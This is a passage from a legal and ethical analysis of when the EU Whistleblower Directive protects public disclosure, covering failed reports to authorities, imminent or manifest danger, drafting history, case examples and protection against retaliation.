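The authority might instead close the case because it considers the breach clearly minor. Countries may allow this if the authority gives her its reasons, and recital 79 says it can be appropriate. So she can't go to the press merely because an official found her report trivial. Recital 70 gives documentation rules as an example of ancillary rules, whose breach may not deserve much of an authority's time. That would make sense if someone had run the test and forgotten to file the results, but it makes little sense for a missing biological weapons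 test on a model that customers are using. Because the standard is objective, the authority can't settle the matter by calling the breach minor.

The hardest case is a slow investigation, where the authority has opened a file and asked for the logs but customers can still use the model. A court would probably accept a genuine investigation as appropriate action even if it is unfinished when the deadline passes, particularly as NEIWA's members report that investigations often take longer than three to six months. Nine and a half months is therefore not really a maximum, because an authority that keeps working on the case, however slowly, may prevent her from meeting the failed-report condition for years. If it opens the file and then does nothing until May, she has a good argument that the condition is met.

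She may also disagree with the result. If the authority makes the company run the test and imposes a fine she finds absurdly small, the breach is still over.

Honest mistakes are riskier here than under Article 6. The failed-report condition requires that no appropriate action was actually taken, whereas the other two conditions require only reasonable grounds for a belief. If inspectors copied the company's servers in January and never told the whistleblower, she could lose her protection even though she had good reason to think nothing had happened. A sympathetic judge might excuse her because the authority had failed in its duty to keep her informed. The national court in *Himov* also asked what "no appropriate action" means, but got no answer to that either.

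### When an authority would be no use

Under the ineffective-authority condition, the engineer does not have to wait before going public. The condition applies if the engineer has reasonable grounds to believe that reporting to an authority risks retaliation, or that there is a low prospect of anyone effectively addressing the breach because of "the particular circumstances of the case". Article 15 gives as examples that someone may conceal or destroy the evidence, or that an authority may be colluding with the perpetrator or involved in the breach. Recital 81 repeats these examples almost word for word and adds no others.

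Almost every whistleblower runs some risk of retaliation. If any risk were enough to justify going public, hardly anyone would have to try an authority first, and the failed-report condition would be nearly pointless. The risk is also an odd reason for going public, since that usually makes retaliation more likely. Górski counts the risk as one way reporting can be ineffective, because a whistleblower isn't meant to lose her job for reporting. On that view, she would probably need a reason to think that reporting to this authority in particular would expose her, for example because one of its officials had given companies the names of earlier whistleblowers. But the words about particular circumstances may apply only to the low prospect of success, so a court could also accept a more general risk of retaliation.

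The company controls the logs, and under recital 62 the risk to that evidence is a good reason for the engineer to bypass the company and report to an authority. To go public without first reporting to the authority, she needs reason to believe that the evidence could disappear even if she did report. This argument mostly fails if she has already copied the logs, because she can give the authority the copy. It is much stronger if the system deletes the logs after 30 days, she can't copy them, and the authority usually takes two months to send an inspector.

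To rely on collusion, a whistleblower needs only reasonable grounds to believe that an authority *may* be in collusion, not proof of a bribe. An official who is negotiating a job with the company while handling its case would probably qualify. So might a ministry that ordered the model and pressed for an early release, because it could be involved in the breach itself. But the Directive doesn't make clear whether the whistleblower must then look for another authority without such ties.

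Courts may apply Article 15 more or less strictly depending on which language version they read. According to Górski, the Polish version translates "reasonable" with a word that suggests the whistleblower has evidence or solid arguments, and "believe" with a word closer to "assess".

### A regulator that is too weak

An honest regulator may be unable to do much because it lacks staff, expertise or power over the company. Article 15 doesn't list this as an example, but its examples follow the words "such as", so the list is open. Countries must give their authorities adequate resources, and under recital 65 an authority should have the capacities and powers to check allegations and address breaches, or at least to refer the report to another authority. The engineer can argue that the Directive directs people to authorities on the assumption that those authorities can act, and that the duty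 to report first makes no sense where they can't.

The difficulty is the phrase "particular circumstances of the case", because a shortage of staff affects every case. If a shortage were enough, nobody in a country with an understaffed regulator would have to report to it before going public. A judge might also think that the engineer should have reported to the regulator and waited three months, after which its failure to act would have met the failed-report condition.

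A backlog at the regulator probably isn't enough by itself to protect someone who goes public, because countries may let authorities deal with serious breaches first when many reports come in. The engineer would have a stronger argument with a fact specific to her case, such as a colleague's report about the same company that the regulator left unanswered for a year.

How much expertise a regulator needs depends on the breach. An inspector who knows little biology can still see from the logs that nobody ran a test. But if the company did run one and the engineer thinks it was too weak to detect a dangerous model, a regulator without specialists may have to take the company's word that it was adequate. One complaint in NEIWA's submission is that knowledge varies among staff at reporting centres. The submission is anonymous, so a worker can't tell from it whether her own country's authority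 has this problem.

*Power over a foreign firm.* Suppose the engineer works for a European subsidiary, and the parent company abroad makes all the decisions and keeps the logs. If the national regulator can't force the parent to hand over the logs, it has to pass her report to an authority that can, if there is one. Even without the logs, the regulator may be able to stop the subsidiary from selling the model. Her argument for going public is strongest if no authority in the EU can get the logs or stop the sales, because the prospect of effective action is then low however well the regulator does its work. But she would need reasonable grounds for believing this, which in practice probably means advice from a lawyer or a written answer from the regulator.

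## The exception for imminent or manifest danger

The danger condition, in Article 15(1)(b)(i) of the Directive, lets a whistleblower go straight to the press if she has reasonable grounds to believe that the breach "may constitute an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest". This applies even if the regulator is honest, well staffed and likely to act on a report. Article 10, on reporting to an authority, makes an express exception for such cases.

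Article 5 of the European Union's Directive defines fourteen terms, but not "danger", "imminent", "manifest" or "public interest". A court therefore has to work out what these mean from ordinary usage, the recitals and the drafting history.

### What the words require

Article 6 applies the standard of "reasonable grounds to believe" to the truth of the information, and Article 15 applies it to the danger. A lab technician might have excellent evidence that her employer dumped a solvent in a river, but no good reason to think that the solvent harms anyone. She would meet Article 6 but not the danger condition in Article 15. A whistleblower whose fear was reasonable at the time does not lose protection because the alarm was false. But Article 15 uses the present tense, so she must still have grounds to believe in the danger when she goes public. If she knows that the company recalled a dangerous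 product on Monday, she can't rely on that danger to go public on Tuesday.

The danger also has to come from "the breach". Suppose a chemical plant follows every rule on storing explosive material but files its waste reports late. The late reports are a breach, but they endanger nobody. An employee who warns the press about the explosives can't use the danger condition, unless the way the plant stores them defeats the purpose of the rules.

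The exception requires a danger to be either imminent, meaning it will cause harm soon, or manifest, meaning it is obvious. It does not have to be both. A long crack in a ferry's hull is a manifest danger even if the ferry will stay in dock until spring. A software fault that will make a ferry's steering fail tonight is an imminent danger even if only a specialist could find it.

The Directive doesn't say how close a danger must be to count as imminent. One possible yardstick is the three to six months that an authority has to give feedback, because harm that comes sooner may come before anyone has acted. It is also unclear whether "imminent" means that harm will probably come soon or that it could come at any moment. Aghajanyan, the Armenian researcher, warned that lacquer could ignite at any moment, and the reported fire came seven years later, so the danger he described was imminent only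 in the second sense. That sense suits stored explosives better, since nobody can predict the date of an accident. But it would make almost any lasting hazard imminent, such as an old dam, so a judge may require more.

"Manifest" must mean obvious to someone who knows what the whistleblower knows. If it meant obvious to everyone, the public would not need a whistleblower, and recital 43 excludes information that is already fully public. The Directive doesn't say whether the danger must be obvious to an expert with that knowledge or to an ordinary person with it. This hardly matters when a lab result shows dangerous bacteria in food, but it could decide the case when the danger rests on a calculation that specialists dispute.

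In the phrase "may constitute a manifest danger", "danger" probably means a chance of harm, which can be obvious even when the harm is uncertain. An open manhole is an obvious danger although most people will walk around it. Without this reading, the phrase sounds contradictory, because something that is only possible can hardly be obvious.

A "danger to the public interest" need not be a danger to life. The Directive covers banking, public procurement and data protection, among other subjects, and its recital 3 describes serious harm to the public interest in terms of significant risks for "the welfare of society". If a payment company has secretly spent its customers' money and will run out on Friday, that danger could qualify even though nobody would be physically hurt. It is less clear whether a danger to one person is enough. Recital 80 mentions harm to "a person's physical integrity",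 in the singular, which helps a nurse who goes public about the treatment of a single patient.

Article 15 doesn't require the danger to be serious or widespread. But according to recital 33, protecting public disclosure involves balancing the employer's interests against the public's, in line with the case law of the European Court of Human Rights. The recital doesn't add a separate balancing test, but a judge could use it to exclude trivial dangers.

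The words "such as" introduce two examples, "an emergency situation or a risk of irreversible damage", and leave room for others. The text does not require the government to have declared the emergency, and it does not clearly require the breach to have caused it. For example, a company that sells protective masks below the legal standard may cause little danger in a normal year but a great deal during an epidemic.

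### A very likely breach and a possible danger

Under Article 5(2), a person can report a breach that hasn't happened yet only if it is "very likely to occur". The threshold for the danger is much lower, because the breach only has to be one that *may* constitute a danger. An employer might argue that the harm must be very likely too, but "very likely" refers to the breach.

Take an aircraft mechanic in two different situations.

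- The airline has already skipped an engine inspection that the law requires. She has good reason to think there is a 1% chance that the engine has a fault that would bring down the plane, which carries 150 people.
- Her manager is considering whether to cancel the inspections for the whole fleet next year. She puts the chance that he will do it at 30%, and she is almost certain that a plane with 150 people on board would then crash.

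In the first situation the breach has happened, and a 1% chance of a crash is probably enough for a danger that "may" exist. In the second, a 30% chance doesn't make the breach very likely, so she has no information on a breach and the danger condition is not considered. The expected number of deaths is about 1.5 in the first situation and 45 in the second. The Directive protects the warning about the smaller risk because it protects reports of breaches, and in the second situation a breach may never happen.

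Her position in the second case improves once the manager signs the order, because the breach is then very likely. She may also keep her protection if she had good reason to think he was about to sign but he later changed his mind, because Article 6 protects people who make reasonable mistakes about the Directive's scope.

The text sets no explicit minimum probability for the danger, but the requirement of reasonable grounds sets a rough one. The mechanic needs some evidence that the engine could fail, and being unable to rule out a failure isn't evidence. Recital 80 is slightly stricter than the article because it omits the word "may" and refers to reasonable grounds to believe that "there is" a danger. An employer could cite this to argue that very remote chances don't count. But recitals only help courts interpret an EU law and can't override its articles, so "may" should prevail.

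### How the negotiators changed the condition

The explanatory memorandum to the European Commission's *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2018) says that people would generally have to tell their employer first, then an authority, and the public only "as a last resort". The Commission wanted information to reach those who could fix the problem early and to spare companies unjustified damage to their reputations. People could skip a channel that didn't work or that they could not reasonably expect to work. The proposal was less strict about future breaches than the final Directive, because it required only that a breach be "likely to occur".

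The Council of the European Union, which represents national governments in EU lawmaking and is separate from the Council of Europe, agreed on its position on 25 January 2019 in *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019). It kept the duty to tell the employer first and raised the threshold for future breaches to "very likely". A person could go straight to a regulator only under an exception, such as a high risk of retaliation. The examples in the recitals included an imminent risk of a "substantial and specific danger" to life, health, safety or the environment. To go public because of a danger, a person also needed reasonable grounds to believe that the internal or external channels had a low prospect of dealing with the breach effectively.

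Negotiations with the European Parliament began four days later. Parliament presumably wanted people to have a freer choice of channels. On 6 March the governments gave their negotiators more flexibility on this point, and the final deal let people go straight to an authority. The two sides settled the last political issues on 11 March. Under the compromise text of 14 March, a later version of the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019), countries should encourage people to report internally first, but those who go directly to an authority keep their protection.

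| | Council position, January 2019 | Compromise, March 2019 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First channel | The employer, with exceptions | The employer or an authority |
| Going public because of danger | Needs a danger and a low prospect of effective action | Needs only a danger |
| Going public because of a low prospect of effective action | Needs a danger as well | Enough without a danger, in particular circumstances |
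| Irreversible damage in the article | An alternative to imminent or manifest danger | An example of it |
| Irreversible damage in the recital | An alternative | An alternative |

The final Directive has the March wording with small changes of language, such as "emergency situation" for "situation of emergency".

The negotiators' most important change was to make each part of a two-part test sufficient. Under the January text, a whistleblower needed both a danger and a low prospect that anyone would deal with the breach. Since March, either can be enough, so an employer can no longer answer a claim of danger by arguing that the regulator would have fixed the problem within a week. The employer can still cite recital 62, under which an authority is better placed to deal with urgent safety problems, but that recital concerns when someone may bypass the employer and doesn't limit Article 15.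 The exception in the Directive's Article 10 confirms that a person who meets the danger condition doesn't have to go to an authority first.

The compromise also dropped a rule in the January text that none of the conditions for public disclosure would apply if the authorities established that a disclosure threatened essential national security interests. The final Directive still leaves national security and classified information to other rules, so this change may make little difference to someone who works with state secrets. It matters more for ordinary industrial information, because a government can't remove the danger condition just by finding that a disclosure threatens national security.

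### Is irreversible damage enough by itself?

Article 15 uses "such as" to give a risk of irreversible damage as an example of an imminent or manifest danger. Recital 80 joins the two with "or", which makes a risk of irreversible damage a separate reason to protect someone. The difference matters when the damage would be permanent but the danger is neither imminent nor manifest.

The recital clearly favours the whistleblower in such a case, but the article is ambiguous. The words "such as" can introduce examples that always belong to a category, as in "vehicles, such as bicycles", or examples that only sometimes do, as in "serious injuries, such as burns". On the first reading, any risk of irreversible damage counts as an imminent or manifest danger. On the second, the danger must also be imminent or manifest.

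The drafting history supports both sides. In January the article had an "or", as the recital still does, so an employer can argue that the negotiators deliberately reduced irreversible damage to an example. The whistleblower can reply that the same negotiators edited the recital in March, removing its closing words, which had limited it to dangers that internal or external reporting would not address, and left the "or" in place. The January text also let authorities reveal a whistleblower's identity to deal with "imminent or irreversible damage", which suggests that its drafters saw imminent and irreversible damage as different things. But they were in a hurry, because Parliament had to vote by 18 April, before the European elections, so the mismatch between the article and the recital may be an oversight.

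The broader reading seems better, because it makes the article and the recital agree, and because the other main change in March made the danger condition easier to meet. But if any risk of irreversible damage were enough, nearly every breach of a safety rule would justify going straight to the press, since the loss of a finger is as irreversible as death. People would have to try an authority first mainly in cases about money and paperwork. A court that accepts the broader reading will probably still limit it, for instance by requiring more than a remote risk or by asking whether the harm could affect the public at large. Someone who relies on a small chance of permanent damage therefore can't be sure of protection under either reading.

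### Food, groundwater and a reactor

*Contaminated food.* A technician at a ready-meal factory finds listeria, a bacterium that can kill elderly people and cause miscarriages, in a batch that went to 400 shops that morning. Her manager refuses to recall it. EU food law forbids the sale of unsafe food, so selling the batch is a breach. The danger is imminent because customers may eat the meals that night, and the lab result makes it manifest. She can call a radio station before calling the food authority, although she should probably call both, since the authority can make the shops remove the meals.

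If the batch is still in the warehouse, the sale is a future breach, so it must be very likely. A delivery order for Monday morning would show that it is, but a complaint from the manager about the cost of throwing the meals away would not.

Suppose a factory leaks a carcinogenic solvent into the groundwater under a village, in breach of a permit that EU environmental law requires. People who drink from the village wells for twenty years will have a higher risk of cancer. The employer could argue that nobody will fall ill this year, and that waiting the three months a regulator needs would add only 1.25% to twenty years of exposure.

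An employee who told the press about a solvent leaking into drinking-water wells could argue that the danger is imminent because people are drinking the water now, even if the illness comes much later. Her stronger argument is that the danger is manifest, because measurements show the leak and scientists agree about what the solvent does. She would probably win. Her case would be much weaker if nobody used the wells, or if experts disagreed about whether the solvent causes cancer at the concentration in the water.

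Suppose that EU nuclear safety rules require backup cooling valves to be inspected every year, and an operator at a nuclear power station discovers that nobody has inspected one for two years. The valve is needed only if the main cooling system fails, and she estimates the chance of an accident at one in 100,000 per year. An accident could contaminate the surrounding region for generations.

The danger is hard to call imminent, except in the sense that an accident could happen on any day. It isn't clearly manifest either. The breach, a missing inspection, is obvious from the records, but it takes a calculation to see how dangerous it is. The word "may" helps her with the low probability, but it doesn't make the danger close or obvious. She can still meet the condition through irreversible damage, but only if that counts even when the danger is neither imminent nor manifest, and the court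 sets no minimum probability that excludes her.

A judge will also notice that the nuclear regulator could have sent an inspector the next morning. The final text gives the judge no reason to hold this against her, but the judge may be more inclined to read the article narrowly because of it. She would be legally safer reporting to the regulator and waiting. By her own estimate, the chance of an accident during a three-month wait is about one in 400,000, and if the regulator then took no appropriate action, she could go public under the failed-report condition.

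## Why danger to the public justifies skipping the regulator

Recital 80 of the Directive restates the danger condition without giving a reason for it. The closest thing to a justification is in recital 33, which mentions transparency, free speech and the public's interest in being safe from harm. Those are reasons to protect public disclosure in general, but they don't explain why someone may bypass an honest regulator that does its job.

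A fuller argument, from the ethics of whistleblowing, is that a regulator may act too late to prevent irreversible harm. People who are warned of a danger can protect themselves, and their claim to know about it outweighs an employee's loyalty to her employer. Each of these premises holds only in some cases.

### Harm that comes before an authority acts

An authority has three to six months to give feedback on a report, but a faulty brake can kill someone the same day. Professionals who keep clients' secrets already accept an exception for emergencies. In Minnesota State's textbook chapter *Confidentiality and its limits*, a professional may break a confidence if the threat involves major harm, is credible and clear, and leaves little or no time to look for another solution.

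But regulators can move much faster than that, and can order a dangerous product off the shelves the same day. Publicity can also help wrongdoers. A factory manager who learns from the news that he has been found out can shred the records before an inspector arrives, and a report that explains a security fault in detail may help criminals exploit it. The law limits how much detail a whistleblower can safely reveal.

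An employee can call the authority and the press on the same day, which avoids the delay but doesn't stop evidence from being shredded. A stronger reason to let her skip the authority is that she usually can't tell how fast it will act. If she had to prove that it would be too slow, she would either lose time finding out or have to guess, and perhaps lose her job if she guessed wrong.

This justifies the exception for imminent dangers, but hardly justifies it for a danger that is only manifest, such as the cracked ferry in dock, because the regulator has plenty of time to act. The Directive covers the ferry, although the textbook's rule would not. The reason must be different, probably that an obvious danger is less likely to be a false alarm.

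### Losses that nobody can repair

It seems better to risk a false alarm than a preventable death. A company that loses sales because of a false warning may win them back, but compensation cannot undo a death that a warning would have prevented.

But false alarms can also do permanent damage. A small firm can go bankrupt within weeks, and frightened patients may stop taking a safe medicine and die of their disease. The ruined firm may get no compensation if the whistleblower made an honest mistake rather than lied.

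The person who raises the alarm may also be a poor judge of technical risk. Suppose ten colleagues see the same test data for a safe product, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly concluding that it is dangerous. If their errors are independent, there is about a 40% chance that at least one colleague makes this mistake, and whoever does is the most likely to call a newspaper. A regulator can ask the other colleagues for their views before deciding whether to warn the public.

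Someone who carelessly misreads a graph fails the requirement of reasonable grounds, but someone who makes a reasonable mistake can still meet it. A low threshold can therefore lead to mistaken reports, as it does with child abuse in the United States. In many places there, teachers and doctors must report any suspicion, and according to Minnesota State, parents whose children bruise easily because of a blood disorder are regularly interrogated. Nobody collects the figures needed to tell whether the benefits outweigh these mistakes. But those rules force people to report, whereas the danger condition only permits them to go public, so an engineer who is unsure can still choose the regulator.

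Irreversible harm alone is a weak reason to skip the regulator, because a false alarm could bankrupt a company, which can also be irreversible. The argument is strongest when the possible harm to the public is much larger than any harm a false alarm could cause.

### What people can do with a warning

In 1969 a student at the University of California, Berkeley told his therapist that he would kill Tatiana Tarasoff, who had refused to date him. The therapist believed him and told the police. They questioned the man and let him go. Nobody warned Tarasoff, and he murdered her that autumn. In 1974 a California court said that a therapist in this position must warn the victim. Two years later the court changed this to a vaguer duty to protect the public.

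The therapist had told the authority, as a cautious rule would require. A warning might have let Tarasoff stay away from the man or ask friends to stay with her. But the case was unusually simple, because one identifiable person was in danger and she could have done something to protect herself. A whistleblower who warns about a reactor may only be able to tell people to leave, and a chaotic evacuation can also kill people.

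The risk of panic is often a reason to word a warning carefully and tell people what to do, such as throw away a meal or not use a heater. It is a reason to stay quiet only where the public can do nothing useful. Even then, publicity might pressure someone who can act, but Weil points out in *Whistleblowing* that this assumes someone with authority will care and respond.

### Loyalty and the claim to know

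Boot (2022) notes in *Whistleblowing, ethics of* that people often regard whistleblowing as wrong unless a stronger reason outweighs the wrong. He thinks going public raises the most ethical questions. The American professional code for engineers that *Whistle-blowing and morality* discusses puts the health, safety and welfare of the public first, ahead of the duty to the employer.

Other reasons apply to everyone. Organisations probably have a weaker claim to secrecy than individuals have to privacy. And people can't decide whether to accept a risk they don't know about. Oxford University Press' *Whistleblowing* mentions a justification of this kind, that whistleblowing is right whenever it increases people's autonomy.

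A regulator can also inform the public, so people's claim to know about a danger doesn't settle who should tell them. That claim matters most in the weeks when the regulator is investigating quietly and people are still using the product, so this premise depends partly on the premise about delay.

Companies also worry that employees who can go to the press may stop reporting internally, and that managers who could fix a fault in an hour will instead read about it in a newspaper. The Directive says that most whistleblowers report internally, but the studies behind that claim predate the Directive, so they can't show what people do once EU law protects public disclosure. That protection could even benefit companies, because fear of a newspaper story gives them more reason to answer internal reports quickly, and recital 57 says that good feedback makes unnecessary public disclosures less likely.

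### The engineers who kept to the chain of command

The space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart shortly after launch in January 1986, killing all seven crew members, because a joint failed in a booster rocket built by Morton Thiokol. Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at the company, had warned his managers in a memo that a failure could cost lives, according to the engineering site GlobalSpec. The company set up a task force, but he later said it lacked resources and support. He and a colleague testified that the engineers unanimously opposed the launch when they learned how cold the launch site was (Los Angeles Times' *Punishing the Whistle-Blowers*), but managers recommended it anyway.

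The engineers who objected all stayed within the normal chain of command, as Boisjoly stresses in his own account on the Online Ethics Center's website. Santa Clara University's *Occidental Engineering Case Study Part 7* concludes that he and Ben Powers, a NASA engineer, could do nothing effective without violating what they saw as their obligations to their employers.

So people with good evidence that others may die can stay silent outside their organisation out of loyalty. It is much less clear that going public would have saved the Challenger crew. The night before the launch, only hours were left, and a call to a television station might not have reached anyone who could stop it. There was more time in 1985, but shuttles kept landing safely despite damaged seals, and each landing would have made a public warning look more like a false alarm. There was also no separate regulator to skip,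 because NASA was both Thiokol's customer and the agency that launched the shuttle. Under the Directive, a case like this might fit the ineffective-authority condition just as well as the danger condition.

The case is also famous because the engineers were right. Textbooks rarely cover engineers who feared a disaster that never came, so the well-known cases make going public look wiser than a representative sample would.

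In another of Weil's examples, people inside several companies knew about a problem with the cargo door of the DC-10 airliner, but nobody exposed it. The door was implicated in a 1974 crash near Paris that killed 346 people. The European Commission's *Impact Assessment* (2018) says that Britain passed its whistleblowing law in 1998 after major incidents in which workers had known what was wrong but were too scared to speak up. A safe way to tell a regulator might have been enough for those workers, so their silence is better evidence for protecting whistleblowers in general than for protecting leaks to the press.

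Speaking up can also fail. *Leaks, Legislation and Freedom of Speech* recounts how workers and a journalist raised concerns about a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, and the local authority ignored them. In 1984, a gas leak at the plant killed thousands of people. Going public gives people a chance to protect themselves, but it doesn't replace an authority that can shut down a plant.

### De George, Davis and later accounts

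The best-known moral test comes from Richard De George, a business ethicist. Lee (2006), in *DeGeorge's Conditions*, quotes it. An engineer may go public about an unsafe product under three conditions:

- The product will do serious and considerable harm.
- She has told her superiors.
- If they did nothing satisfactory, she has exhausted the channels inside the company, including the board of directors.

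She has a *duty* to go public only if she also has documented evidence that would convince a reasonable, impartial observer, and strong evidence that going public will prevent the harm.

De George is stricter than the Directive about going to the employer first and more lenient about the regulator, which his conditions don't mention. An engineer who has been to the board may call a newspaper without contacting an authority. But a board may not meet for a month, which is too late if the product could kill someone tomorrow. TU Delft's *When is whistle blowing morally required?* is less strict, and says she need only use as many internal procedures as "the danger to others and her own safety make reasonable". A greater danger therefore excuses more skipped steps, whereas under the Directive she either meets the danger condition or doesn't.

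Davis (1996), in *Some Paradoxes of Whistleblowing*, objected that this theory doesn't fit what we know about whistleblowers. Boisjoly became famous as a whistleblower for telling a presidential commission about the launch decision, after the crew had died. Many whistleblowers fail to prevent anything, and they suffer badly for trying. *Whistle-blowing and morality* cites a claim by the researcher Alford that most of those who are fired lose their homes. Davis therefore thinks that the duty to speak comes "from complicity in wrongdoing rather than from the ability to prevent harm" (quoted by Oxford University Press). On his view, an engineer who stays silent is a party to the wrong because of her own work.

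Complicity is a poor justification for the danger condition. A cleaner at a chemical plant who finds a report about illegally poisoned water on a desk isn't complicit in anything, but the Directive protects her as much as the chemist who wrote it. Kline (2006) similarly argues in *On complicity theory* that Davis's theory can't explain why governments and the public protect whistleblowers even though the company may lose its reputation, jobs and shareholder value. This objection seems right about the law, but Davis could answer that he wanted to explain why a person has a duty to speak, not why the state should protect her.

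Later accounts differ on how much danger matters. Delmas (2015) considers leaking government secrets wrong at first sight but sometimes permissible, partly because leaks can expose serious wrongdoing and inform public debate. *A justification of whistleblowing* defines whistleblowing as revealing corruption that is an immediate or potential danger to the public. It doesn't treat an intention to prevent harm as sufficient, and also discusses whether the disclosure is informative, truthful and backed by evidence.

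De George therefore makes serious public harm essential, and *A justification of whistleblowing* requires at least a danger to the public. Davis's theory and the appeal to autonomy don't require danger. They can support disclosures about conduct that endangers nobody, but they don't explain why danger in particular should let someone skip the regulator.

### Comparing disclosure now with a report first

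Suppose an employee of a company that makes gas heaters suspects that a valve leaks carbon monoxide. If she is right, one customer dies every two weeks. The authority would investigate quietly for 12 weeks before warning the public, and six people would die in that time. A newspaper story today would prevent only four of those deaths, because some customers would miss or ignore it. If she is wrong, the story costs the company and its customers €5 million and prevents no deaths, whereas the authority would have cleared the heater without publicity.

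To put deaths and money on one scale, the example values preventing a death at €5 million. Many people dislike such figures, but the comparison needs one. Let *p* be the probability that the danger is real, *B* the value of the harm that an earlier warning averts, and *C* the cost of a false alarm. Going public now is better than reporting first if

*pB* > (1 − *p*)*C*, which is the same as *p* > *C* / (*B* + *C*).

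| Situation | *p* | *B* | *C* | *pB* | (1 − *p*)*C* | *p* needed | Better choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting case | 30% | €20m | €5m | €6m | €3.5m | 20% | Public now |
| Weaker evidence | 10% | €20m | €5m | €2m | €4.5m | 20% | Authority first |
| Authority warns the public after three weeks | 30% | €5m | €5m | €1.5m | €3.5m | 50% | Authority first |
| False alarm ruins the company | 30% | €20m | €20m | €6m | €14m | 50% | Authority first |
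| Small chance of a disaster, earlier warning saves 1,000 people | 1% | €5,000m | €20m | €50m | €19.8m | 0.4% | Public now |

The example illustrates the reasoning and is not a legal test. No article of the Directive requires a judge to calculate expected costs. The calculation also leaves out the public's claim to be informed and what happens to the employee.

They do help explain why the Directive accepts a danger that is *either* imminent or manifest. If the danger is imminent, more harm happens before the authority acts, so *B* is large and can make up for some doubt. If it is manifest, *p* is close to 100% and a false alarm is very unlikely, so even a small *B* is enough.

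The disaster in the last row is more troubling, because a high enough death toll can justify going public even if the accident is very unlikely. If the true probability is 0.1% instead of 1%, the expected benefit falls to €5 million and she should go to the authority first. Hardly anyone can tell 1% from 0.1% for an accident that has never happened, so the decision may depend on the employee's guess. If several colleagues have seen the same evidence, the one who guesses highest is the most likely to go public.

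## What a protected person may reveal, and what the employer may not do

Once a public disclosure qualifies for protection, the Directive forbids the employer to punish the whistleblower. It also frees her from liability for revealing the information, but only if she had reasonable grounds to believe that revealing it was necessary to expose the breach. An engineer who also publishes information she had no reasonable grounds to think necessary can therefore be sued over it, even if she was right to go to the press.

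### Retaliation

Article 19 of the European Union's Directive prohibits "any form of retaliation", including threats and attempts, and lists fifteen examples. These probably matter most to skilled staff:

- dismissal, suspension and refusal to renew a temporary contract
- a bad performance assessment or reference
- blacklisting across a sector or industry
- financial loss, and harm to a person's reputation, particularly on social media

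In a field with only a dozen possible employers, blacklisting can do more lasting damage than dismissal. Article 19 describes blacklisting as the result of a formal or informal agreement across the sector or industry. If a manager phones one friend at a rival firm to warn him about an engineer, that probably isn't such an agreement. The call may still count as a bad reference or as harm to her reputation, but her main problem is that she may never learn about it.

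Under recital 87, the ban on retaliation also covers acts by others that the employer encourages or tolerates, such as bullying by colleagues. Countries must also penalise people who retaliate. But according to the European Commission's *Implementation and application of Directive 2019/1937* (2024), several national laws don't cover threats or attempts to retaliate, and some set penalties that seem too low to deter anyone.

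### Proving why she lost her job

Few employers will admit that they dismissed someone for talking to the press, and the company holds most of the evidence about its real reason. Article 21(5) therefore shifts the burden of proof:

1. The whistleblower shows that she made a report or a public disclosure.
2. She shows that she suffered a detriment, such as a dismissal.
3. The court presumes that the employer acted in retaliation.
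4. The employer must then prove that it had "duly justified grounds".

Under Recital 93, she should also show *prima facie* that her disclosure met the Directive's conditions, by producing enough evidence for the court to accept this unless the employer disproves it. She doesn't have to show any link between the disclosure and the dismissal, and the European Commission criticises countries that require this.

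Suppose the engineer tells a newspaper about the missing test on 3 March 2027, and the company dismisses her on 24 March. The dismissal letter says the company is cutting two of the ten jobs in her team to save money. In court she produces the article, the logs that made her believe there was a danger, and the letter, and the company then has to justify dismissing her.

The company produces the minutes of a January board meeting that approved the two job cuts. These prove that two people had to go, but not that she had to be one of them. If the board also decided in January that the two newest employees would leave, and she is one of them, the company will probably win. If her manager chose the names on 10 March and cites poor performance, although he rated her excellent in December, the company will probably lose.

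The case is harder if the January rule did select her, but the manager also wrote to a colleague that he was glad to get rid of "the leaker". The company has a justified ground, which is all the article requires. Under recital 93, however, it should also show that the dismissal was "not linked in any way" to the disclosure, and the manager's message makes this difficult. The article takes precedence over the recital, so the company probably has the better argument if it can prove it would have dismissed her anyway.

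A similar dispute arose in Ireland in 2016, before the Directive existed. As Abazi and colleagues recount, two managers at Lifeline Ambulances told the tax authority that the company was paying staff mileage expenses in place of taxable wages. Less than three months later, the company decided to make both men redundant. It relied on a consultant's review that had recommended cutting three posts, but it cut only theirs. The judge also noted the timing and signs of hostility. He could not yet find that the report had caused the dismissals, but he thought the men had substantial grounds for saying so, and he ordered the company to continue their contracts and pay until the dispute was over. Under the Directive, the company would have had to prove its reasons.

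Courts don't always apply the presumption. In November 2025 an Irish court refused interim relief, a temporary order, to a police officer who had raised concerns about the safety of leather holsters. He said the force had punished him by denying him enhanced sick pay. The court expected him to prove the connection and thought he had applied too late. Abazi and colleagues argue that the presumption should have applied, because Article 21(5) refers to "proceedings" without limiting them to the final stage. That seems right, since interim relief is for people who can't wait for a final judgment.

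A whistleblower who wins should receive full compensation, which under recital 94 includes lost wages, future loss of income, legal expenses and pain and suffering. Recital 95 warns against letting employers pay compensation instead of giving whistleblowers their jobs back, because large organisations might do so systematically. The Whistleblowing International Network's *HOW EFFECTIVE IS WHISTLEBLOWER PROTECTION IN THE EU?* (2026) reports persistent gaps in national remedies.

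If the engineer goes public under her own name, her case is easier to prove because the newspaper article shows that she made the disclosure. But under recital 82 she can no longer claim confidentiality. If she stays anonymous and the company later identifies her, she has the same protection against retaliation, but she has to prove that she was the source, perhaps with saved messages to the journalist. The company can also argue that it didn't know she was the source when it dismissed her, so the disclosure can't have been the reason.

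### Contracts and lawsuits

The engineer's contract almost certainly contains a confidentiality clause. Under Article 21(2), a qualifying disclosure does not breach any restriction on disclosing information, provided she meets the necessity condition. Recital 91 applies this to loyalty clauses and non-disclosure agreements, and rules out civil, criminal, administrative and employment-related liability. The agreement still covers everything else, so she can't tell a competitor about next year's products.

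Under Article 24, no "agreement, policy, form or condition of employment" can waive or limit the Directive's rights and remedies. The company also cannot make her agree in advance to take disputes to private arbitration if that would limit those rights or remedies.

Neither provision mentions *non-disparagement agreements*, which are promises not to criticise a company. OpenAI used to ask departing staff in the United States to make them. A statement that a company skipped a mandatory safety test is both criticism and information on a breach. If such a promise could stop the engineer from making that statement, the company could escape the Directive by renaming its confidentiality clause. The promise may still bind her if she wants to call the chief executive a coward, because nobody needs that opinion to understand the breach.

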